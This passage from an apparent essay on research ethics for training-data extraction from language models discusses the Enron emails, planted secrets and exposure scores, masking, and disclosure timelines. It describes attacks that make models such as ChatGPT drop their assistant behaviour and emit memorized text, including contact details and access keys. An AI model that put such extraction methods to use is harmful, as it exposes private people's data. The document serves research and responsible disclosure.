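The Enron emails are a harder case, because employees wrote them to one another and never published them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released several hundred thousand of them while investigating the company. Many employees had sent social security and credit card numbers. The collection also contains thousands of addresses of people outside Enron.

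Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, defend using the Enron emails on the grounds that they are public and that the paper discloses nothing new. They also appeal to "accepted norms" for older datasets like this. The disclosure argument is fair, because the emails have circulated for more than twenty years and another study that reports only totals barely adds to the exposure. The appeal to norms is weaker, because it shows only that other researchers do the same. By the standard of contextual integrity, the emails have changed context twice without their writers' agreement, first from a workplace to a regulator's investigation and then to research unrelated to Enron's conduct.

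Whether a study needs real emails depends on its question. Carlini, Liu and colleagues had found that small language models memorized secrets the researchers had planted. To check that the planting itself wasn't the cause, they needed secrets that nobody had planted. They trained models on individual employees' real emails and extracted three of ten secret numbers. The paper identifies the employees by letters and gives only the type of each number.

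Borkar and colleagues had less need to use real people's data. They inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia passages, each address once, to study how training on some addresses affects the memorization of others. The resulting text was already artificial. The study depended on how often the addresses shared names with each other and with the surrounding text, and invented names could have copied that pattern. The researchers also explain that they left out credit card numbers partly because such data are not publicly available. Carlini, Liu and colleagues had found some in the same emails, which suggests that researchers who rely on a collection being public may not know everything in it.

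### Planted secrets and the exposure score

A planted secret avoids these problems because it belongs to nobody. *The Secret Sharer* introduced a way to measure how well a model has memorized one:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of values the secret could have had. The rank is the secret's position when the researcher sorts those values from most to least probable under the model.

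Suppose a researcher plants the sentence "The locker code at Pellam Row is 4827" in the training data. After training, the researcher computes the probability of the same sentence with each of the 10,000 possible codes. The exposure depends on where 4827 comes in the list:

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 500 | 4.32 | 5% |
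| 20 | 8.97 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |

Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves. At rank 20, someone who tries codes in the model's order needs 20 guesses, compared with about 5,000 on average without the model. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) says to expect an exposure of about 1 when a model has memorized nothing. The luck column is 2 to the power of minus the exposure. A single score of 4 is weak evidence because a secret has about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring that high by luck, so researchers plant many secrets and look at the median.

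The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible values, so researchers can't compare exposures across different kinds of secret. For a nine-digit number, the maximum is about 29.9. Scoring all billion values takes a lot of computation, but researchers can estimate the exposure from a random sample as −log₂ of the share of sampled values that are at least as probable as the secret under the model. With a thousand samples, they can measure exposures up to about 10.

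An ordinary user might not see a secret even if its exposure is high. In one experiment, Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a nine-digit number that ranked first of a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. The number began with 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong.

They also used the method on Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, so an attack on the real data could have revealed private messages. The researchers planted random word sequences in the training data between 1 and 10,000 times, so they could measure memorization without looking for a real user's secrets. Even at 10,000 copies, the exposure reached only 10, which means the model gave the planted words about a thousand times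 the probability expected by chance, but they were still far from its most likely output.

### What planted secrets fail to represent

Carlini, Liu and colleagues reported that the wording around a planted secret made little difference. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, found a design choice that makes a very large difference. The researchers fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Among the examples they planted 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference code that the model had to repeat in its answer.

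When the customer's question also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from there, and the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances of each customer. Given a question with a different code, the model repeated the new one. When the researchers blacked out the code in the question and left it in the answer, the model had to memorize it, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

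An auditor who plants codes in the questions could therefore conclude that a training method is safe, even though planting them only in the answers would reveal severe memorization. The result also suggests that a developer who removes personal details from the questions in a fine-tuning set but misses them in the answers might make the model more likely to memorize the details that remain.

Two other choices changed the results without changing how often a secret appeared. The first was when in training the secret was planted. With eight appearances and a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), the median exposure was 3.68 for secrets planted early and 13.29 for those planted late. With a learning rate that shrank over time, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early secrets and 1.32 for late ones. The second was how often the other planted secrets appeared.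 Secrets that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others also appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often. Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect with real addresses. Adding more addresses made the existing ones up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract. Real records can therefore affect one another too, but a developer can hardly know which ones do.

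Real personal data is also messier. A phone number might occur in an email signature, a staff list and a forum post, with different words around it each time, whereas researchers often plant one fixed sentence and repeat it. Carlini and colleagues raised this objection in the GPT-2 study, and used the Reddit links partly because they had occurred naturally. Schwarzschild and colleagues think random codes may be reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but they doubt that models memorize abstract facts about a person in the same way. They draw conclusions only about trends and comparisons. Planted secrets are best used this way, because they can show that one way of training makes a model leak more than another, but not how many real people's details a model would reveal.

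### Invented people and researchers' own keys

Some substitutes look more like real data and can include context that a random number lacks, such as a job or a signature. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran tests on invented emails with senders' names and addresses, generated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hubble researchers planted invented biographies.

Invented data can still contain real people's contact details. A random ten-digit phone number may belong to someone, and a language model asked for a plausible email address may produce one it has memorized. Researchers can avoid this by replacing contact details with ones nobody can own, such as addresses ending in ".example" or phone numbers that regulators set aside for fiction.

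Researchers can use their own access keys, as Zhao and colleagues say they did in their controlled experiment. These keys have exactly the provider's format, and if one leaks, the researchers bear the consequences and can cancel it. But Zhao and colleagues assigned the keys to code samples at random, which can't reproduce how unevenly keys spread through public code, where a few copies in popular packages may matter more than hundreds elsewhere.

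### How researchers mask what they extract

When researchers do extract real data, they have to decide what readers will see. Five studies chose different methods:

| Study | What readers see | What the researchers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (GPT-2) | One person's contact details, partly blacked out, with that person's permission | The rest of those details, and other people's |
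| Yang and colleagues (CodeParrot) | Code with new names for its variables and functions | Network addresses, usernames, passwords and other strings |
| Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) | The two ends of six access keys | The middle of each key, and the models' raw output |
| Nazare and colleagues (October 2026) | Totals | The passages, their translations and every extracted detail |
| Ahmed and colleagues (books) | Full output for two books in the public domain | Full output for the books in copyright |

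Naming the source is sometimes right. One of the CodeParrot examples is a function from a project with an open-source licence. Yang and colleagues printed it unmasked and linked to the project, so readers can see whose work it is. For the example that contained a password, they hid the source to protect the programmer.

### Whether masking works

Suppose a paper reports that a model revealed the phone number of the invented Maren Oskwith, and prints it as 555-730-••••. As in the self-audit, four unknown digits leave 10,000 possible numbers. That would deter a casual caller, but it protects much less against someone who has other information. If a local directory lists 25 numbers beginning with 555-730, only 25 possibilities remain, and the name may identify the right one. If another paper prints the same number with the first six digits hidden instead, a reader who has both papers has the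 whole number.

A reader can also use the model to recover the masked part of Maren Oskwith's number. There are ten thousand candidates, as many as there are possible locker codes at Pellam Row, and the reader can rank them in the same way. If the model has memorized the number, the right candidate may well rank first. The published example even shows which model to query and what prompt to use. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues accept that masking is incomplete. Hiding the entire number, the name, and the prompt would at least not help the reader find the number.

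The surrounding words can be enough to reveal a masked number, even without the model. An unusual phrase of eight or ten words often occurs on only one web page, and a search engine will find that page with the number in full. Carlini and colleagues used this method to confirm that GPT-2's output was memorized, and they found the text "relatively easily". This puts the public-data defence at odds with partial masking, because masking protects the person better when the original is hard to find, and it is a stretch to call such information public.

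Access keys show the same problem in a purer form. The keys of the invented company Fernlock have 24 random characters after a fixed opening. If a paper shows the first four and the last four of these and hides the other 16, then

62¹⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸

keys fit, far too many to guess. But the eight visible characters have about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. In a collection of a million Fernlock keys, the chance that any other key shares them is about 1 in 200 million. Anyone who already has a collection of leaked keys can use the visible ends to pick out the right one. All six of Zhao and colleagues' keys were in public code, so others could have collected them in full. Printing only the name of the provider would have supported their conclusion equally well.

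The CodeParrot examples are harder to search for because Yang and colleagues changed the names in the code as well as masking the strings, so an ordinary text search would probably fail. But this kind of masking produces what software engineers call Type-2 clones, copies in which only the names and values differ, and engineers have long had tools for finding them. CodeParrot's training data is public, so someone could run such a tool over it. The visible code in the password example is short and does something common, so the search might return hundreds of files. A longer or more distinctive excerpt would be easier to trace.

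Reporting only totals is the safest of these methods. Nazare and colleagues report that GPT-Neo 1.3B produced one correct phone number from the German prompts. To learn whose it was, a reader would have to repeat the attack on 3,000 passages. *The Secret Sharer* replaces employees' names with letters, which gives similar protection. Anyone can search the Enron emails for social security numbers, but the paper doesn't lead them to a particular person.

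### Storage, deletion and release

Masking personal details in a paper leaves them unmasked in generated outputs, search logs and backups, and sometimes on other companies' computers. Nazare and colleagues sent the English passages, which contained real personal data, to Google's Gemini service for translation, and sent search queries based on some of the translations to another company, Tavily. They disclose both transfers, and they generated the paraphrases on their own machines to avoid sending more data. The translations came from Gemma 3, an open model, so with enough hardware they could have produced those locally too.

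Teams often need to know whether two outputs contain the same detail. They can check this by replacing each detail with a hash, a short code computed from a text in a way that nobody can run backwards. Hashing is safe for a Fernlock key, which has about 10⁴³ possible values, but not for a ten-digit phone number, which has only 10¹⁰. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try every phone number in ten seconds and see which one matches. For phone numbers, the team should mix a long secret value into every hash and destroy that value at the end of the project.

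Deletion has to cover models as well as text. A model fine-tuned on Enron emails can reproduce addresses from them, so publishing the model may publish the addresses. Zhao and colleagues' method trains a second, local model to imitate a commercial one, and the local model may then hold the same keys. Deleting the recorded outputs would not change the local model. Code releases also need care, because notebooks, a common format for research code, save results next to the commands that produced them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a repository's full history can retain credentials that its owner has deleted, so removing a file from the latest version is not enough.

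Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Nazare and colleagues give a date for deleting the data they extracted. Nazare and colleagues have a reason to keep it, since they offer the passages to other researchers who have a legitimate purpose, an institution that will vouch for them and a signed agreement. Sharing the passages helps replication, but thousands of real contact details stay stored indefinitely, and each approved request creates another copy. A fixed deletion date would limit both problems.

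### The cost to replication

Readers can't check the details that researchers withhold. If a paper shows only the two ends of a key, nobody outside the team can tell whether it was a sample key from a provider's documentation. Without the passages that Nazare and colleagues used, nobody can measure how many of the model's correct answers it could have guessed from the prompt. They have published their code, and the Pile is widely available, so another team could rebuild the dataset. But the translations came from a hosted service, and they warn that the results may differ if the provider changes or withdraws the model.

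Releasing a score for each passage, without the text, would let others check the statistics. If the scores are labeled with positions in the Pile, another team can look up the text and repeat the analysis, but anyone else can use the same labels to list people whose details a model reveals. Random labels prevent this but make the scores much less useful. Giving positions only to researchers who sign an agreement is a reasonable compromise, and it avoids sending copies of the text.

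For books, the missing evidence is easier to replace, because a sceptic can buy the novel and try the attack. Ahmed and colleagues also published the full output for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, so readers can judge how well their measure works. But once a company withdraws a model completely, nobody can regenerate the output that researchers withheld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025.

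Invented data doesn't have this drawback. Schwarzschild and colleagues have nothing to mask in their synthetic data, and they plan to release all of it so that others can repeat both the training and the tests.

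## Whom to tell, and when to publish

Masking a phone number in a paper doesn't stop the model from outputting it for other users. Researchers who extract memorized text also have to decide whom to warn and how long to wait before describing the attack. The team that attacked ChatGPT in 2023 and the team that extracted books from four commercial models both used responsible disclosure, a practice from software security in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it, gives them time to act, and then publishes.

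### Why software researchers set a deadline

Both teams waited 90 days, the deadline long used by Project Zero, a Google group that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Before using a deadline, its researchers spent more than a decade letting software companies decide when a flaw became public (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and companies never fixed some flaws. The deadline worked better. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. The group published the other 60 without a fix.

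Attackers often find the same flaws that researchers do, so it is risky for a company to take its time after a researcher reports one. If someone else has a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, they have a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month wait. If the monthly chance is 40%, the three-month chance is 78%.

AI has increased this risk. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers have become faster too. Under the policy Silvanovich announced on 13 November 2026, the group publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The wait falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Companies had warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

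Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For flaws that Anthropic reports to others from January 2027, the wait drops from 90 days to 30 for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest. Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those that require a change to a technical standard. Its policy doesn't set a waiting period for outsiders who find a leak in one of Anthropic's own models.

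Project Zero used to wait an extra 30 days after a fix so that users could install it. Silvanovich dropped this because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. That reason for waiting applies to people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, but it never applied to users of a hosted chatbot, who have nothing to install.

### The ChatGPT case

Nasr and colleagues, whose tests of nine open models appear in the first section, also attacked ChatGPT through gpt-3.5-turbo. When they tried the attack they had used on the open models, it seemed to have memorized almost nothing. They suspected that OpenAI's training of the model as a chat assistant was hiding the memorized text, and they found a kind of input that made it stop behaving like an assistant. It then produced training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. In the strongest setting, more than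 5% of its output was exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers couldn't check the output against it. Instead, they combined several public web collections into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for exact matches. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples, several megabytes of text, for about $200 in query fees, and estimated that spending more would yield about a gigabyte. Their count leaves out any memorized text missing from the public collections. The attack was untargeted, but some of the output contained real email addresses and phone numbers.

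| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | One of the researchers notices odd behaviour in ChatGPT while working on another paper |
| 31 July | A first analysis finds long passages of ChatGPT's output in the Pile |
| Early August | Other people notice the same behaviour but don't realize that the output is training data |
| 30 August | The researchers send OpenAI a draft of their paper |
| 28 November | They publish |

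The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days from the date of the draft. But by then they had known for 30 days that ChatGPT was repeating training data. By early August other people had found the behaviour too, and at least one had posted about it publicly. Any of them could have worked out that the output was training data. A short warning on 1 August, with a few matching passages, would have let OpenAI start work a month earlier. The researchers may have wanted firmer evidence first, since a company can easily dismiss a vague report. But a warning doesn't have to be a finished paper, and they could still have counted the 90 days from the date of the full draft.

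Under a 30-day deadline, the paper would have been published on 29 September. The early August discoveries support a shorter wait, because they are an actual case of the rediscovery that worries Silvanovich. But nobody is known to have recognized the training data before the paper appeared, so the more dangerous half of the finding seems to have stayed private for the three months OpenAI had.

The researchers also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied, including GPT-Neo, Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA. They had attacked those models with existing techniques, so secrecy would have protected little. The makers could still clean the data for the next version and tell users what the current one might reveal.

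Nasr and colleagues believed publication was safe by November. The attack had not worked on any other commercial model they had tried, and they wanted to warn developers against using language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards.

### Blocking an exploit or fixing a vulnerability

When the researchers explained their attack on ChatGPT, they distinguished two things a developer might fix. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could attack, and an *exploit* is a particular attack that uses it. Suppose a website passes whatever visitors type straight to its database. A filter that rejects one destructive command stops one exploit, but the site is still vulnerable because it passes everything else on.

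The exploit against ChatGPT was one kind of input, and OpenAI could easily filter it out or train the model to refuse it. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a large amount of text and could be made to stop acting as a chat assistant. Blocking the input would leave that text in the model's parameters, so a different exploit might still extract it.

Later work supports this. In 2023, the team had one attack, which worked on one commercial model. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks, which recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. We would expect a second attack to work if safety training hides memorized text without erasing it. The book study supports the same conclusion, since it used yet another procedure, which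 worked on newer models from four companies.

Ninety days is plenty of time to block an input but may be far too short to retrain a large model on cleaner data, so a developer who receives a report has an incentive to make the quick repair and stop there. The researchers expected this and argued that developers should test the underlying model as well as the finished chatbot. They acknowledged that a developer could fairly reply that the later safety training is meant to address the underlying model's faults, so finding them there proves little about the product. They therefore recommended testing both, and then the whole system that people use. ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users at the time, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them had noticed how often it could emit training data.

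Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose an attack succeeded once in a thousand tries, and after the developer reports a fix, a researcher tries it a thousand times without success. If nothing had changed, that would still happen with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The researcher needs about 3,000 failures to bring this below 5%, and even then has learned only that one exploit no longer works well. Silvanovich describes a similar problem with ordinary software that runs on a company's own machines. Her team often exchanges several messages with a company before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed, which is one reason the team's publication date no longer depends on a fix.

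### When the attack still works at the deadline

On 9 September 2025, within weeks of their first success, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the book extraction and said that they would publish after 90 days. The first three companies acknowledged the message. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers went ahead with publication.

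An acknowledgement shows only that a company has received a report. The company may not consider the finding a flaw, or may not think it worth fixing. If a company tells Google Project Zero that it won't fix something, the group publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the company's response. By that standard, Ahmed and colleagues had no reason to keep waiting.

The software argument for publishing unfixed flaws doesn't fit language models well. Google Project Zero maintains that such reports barely help attackers, because a typical report covers only one step in a longer attack, and someone with the skill to build the remaining steps could usually have found another way in. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal training data may need no further steps, so anyone could copy it from the paper and use it the day the paper appears.

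Publishing the book study was defensible because its readers gained so little, since there are easier ways to get a popular novel. If the same paper had described a way to get home addresses, publishing the working method would have given every reader an ability that few people had before. The companies' failure to act would not have made the people at those addresses any safer.

In such a case, researchers can publish the finding at the deadline without the method, naming the model, describing the type of data and reporting how often the attack succeeded. Project Zero already separates the finding from the method. Willis (2025) announced that, about a week after each report, the group would reveal which company had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. He called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The alert was meant to help companies that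 build on someone else's software, since they often learn of a flaw late. People who have fine-tuned an open model or built a product on it are in the same position.

An alert about a chatbot may reveal more than one about a phone's software, because millions of people can start experimenting with the chatbot immediately. If the alert says that the chatbot leaks phone numbers, they know what to look for. But users and regulators can't respond to a danger they haven't been told about, and an alert doesn't have to include the wording of any prompt.

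Withholding the method forever would remove the deadline that pushes a company to act. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions when publication would probably cause very widespread harm "that delaying disclosure would help prevent". The group has granted them five times in 12 years. For Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, it waited 216 days.

Delaying publication protects people if the developer is, for example, retraining its model without the leaked addresses and expects to finish in two months. If the developer has done nothing and announced no plans, waiting longer leaves those people exposed to anyone who finds the attack independently. The researcher could then publish the finding without the method and give the method to a data protection regulator, who can put pressure on the developer. A delay can't change copies of a model that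 people have already downloaded, but it might give those who run public services on the model time to add a filter.

Active misuse calls for faster disclosure. Google Project Zero publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw against real users, and Anthropic has the same limit. In software, early publication lets users protect themselves by switching off a feature or disconnecting a device. A person whose address a chatbot is revealing can't switch off the chatbot, so a seven-day rule makes sense for publishing a warning but not for publishing the prompt that extracts the address.

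### The key's owner, the person and the publisher

The developer can change the model, but it is often not the person in danger, and sometimes someone else can act faster.

| What the model revealed | Who can act | What they can do | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access key | Its owner, or the company that issued it | Cancel it | Any use of the key before then |
| A home address | The developer | Block it in the output and leave it out of the next model | Anyone's knowledge of the address |
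| A book | The developer and the rights holder | Block long copies; agree on a licence or sue | Copies that people have already made |
| Any of these, in a downloadable model | The developer | Warn users and release a cleaner version | Copies of the old model |

Access keys are the easiest case. Once the owner cancels a key, it no longer works, even if the model can still output it. The owner doesn't need to know how the key was extracted, so researchers can identify the key and the public file where it appears without revealing anything about the attack. They should tell the owner as soon as they have confirmed the match, without waiting for the developer's 90 days to pass. If they can't identify the owner, they can tell the company that issued the key.

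Zhao and colleagues describe the six keys they recovered from commercial models as "masked and disclosed responsibly". They point out that a leaked key can harm its owner, the company that issued it, and the model's developer, but they don't report telling any of them. They may have done so privately. If they didn't, masking kept the paper's readers from using the keys but didn't alert the owners that their keys were in public code and in at least one model.

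All six keys were for DeepSeek or Google services, so notifying the issuers would have taken only two messages. Reporting unconfirmed keys would be much less useful. If as few of them were real as among the candidate OpenAI keys in the controlled tests, an issuer would receive roughly 49 false reports for each true one. The issuer could check them automatically, but a warning sent to an individual programmer would just confuse them.

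A home address is a harder case because nobody can cancel it. Notice could still help someone who is hiding from a violent relative, or someone who could get an old web page taken down. Many others would worry but be unable to do anything about it. The researchers would also have to use the extracted details to get in touch, and if the model had mixed up two people's facts, they might alarm the wrong person. The GPT-2 team contacted one person, whose details they wanted to print. Contacting everyone whose details appear in megabytes of output would take much more work.

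A sensible minimum is for researchers to contact people before printing anything about them, and to contact anyone who seems to face a particular danger. For everyone else, the researchers can give the developer enough information to find the leaked records, since the developer has the training data and can block or remove the records in bulk. If the developer refuses, the case for telling people directly becomes stronger, because people who know about the leak can complain to a regulator themselves.

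Google Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties affected by a flaw. It has found that sharing leads to leaks and slower fixes, and that nobody applies consistent rules about whom to include. The risk of leaks justifies withholding the extraction method from people whose data was extracted, but not the fact that their own key or address was exposed. The objection about consistency is stronger, because a team that warns the three people it happens to recognize and ignores 900 others has treated the 900 badly unless it can explain the difference.

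Rights holders have less need of early warning. Ahmed and colleagues describe notifying the four AI companies but don't mention notifying any authors or publishers. A publisher can't repair a model, and a three-month delay does little harm to a novel that is already widely available. But the publisher does have an interest in the evidence. If only the developer knows about the extraction, it could change or retire the model before the rights holder can repeat the test, even with no intention of hiding anything. Researchers can protect the rights holder's position by storing the full output, dates and settings securely until any dispute is over.

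### Where to send a report

Some AI companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, but memorized data doesn't fit neatly into their programmes. Google (2023) published the clearest criteria. It offered rewards for attacks that reconstruct training text, but only if the text contained sensitive, non-public information, and it directed reports of copyrighted output to a separate channel. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also list training data extraction as a category. Google's 2023 criteria describe extraction as "also called membership inference", although most researchers treat the two as different attacks.

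Under the 2023 criteria, a memorized private email would clearly qualify for a reward and a novel clearly wouldn't. Contact details like those from ChatGPT probably wouldn't qualify if they were still on a public web page. The criteria are less clear if the person has deleted the page, or if the leak is a working access key, which is highly sensitive even when it sits in public code. Researchers who test public data to avoid harming anyone will therefore tend to find leaks that earn no reward.

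Google announced a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with up to $30,000 for a single report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The qualifying flaws include "sensitive data exfiltration", for which SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $15,000. In security, exfiltration usually means taking data from someone's account or a company's systems. Extracting a phone number that a model has memorized might also count, but a researcher would be wise to ask Google first.

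OpenAI's rules are less specific on this point. Its *safety bug bounty* excludes general ways around a model's safeguards, but may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An extraction exploit has a better chance of qualifying than the vulnerability behind it, because blocking one kind of input is a discrete step and removing memorized text from a model is not. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the programme explicitly covers leaks of OpenAI's own proprietary information. OpenAI would probably judge a leak of a stranger's phone number case by case.

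A report can be worth sending even without a reward, but sending it doesn't guarantee legal protection. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the country's main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, which means testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't mention memorized training data, so a researcher would have to argue that memorization is a security flaw. It also doesn't stop a company from closing the researcher's account or suing over its terms of use. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass technical protections to study generative AI. Studies like the Claude and GPT-4.1 book experiments therefore have less legal certainty than those that send a model ordinary requests.

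Conferences have some influence too, because researchers want to publish there. The USENIX Security Symposium, where the GPT-2 attack appeared, required papers submitted to its 2025 meeting to discuss ethics. The requirement treats memorized data like any other possible harm, and researchers can meet it without saying whom they warned. The ethics statement by Zhao and colleagues covers masking, use of the keys and release of the output, but not notification. Reviewers of extraction studies could ask for the details that Ahmed and colleagues gave in a single paragraph: when the researchers recognized the leak, whom they told and on what date, and whether the attack still worked when they published.
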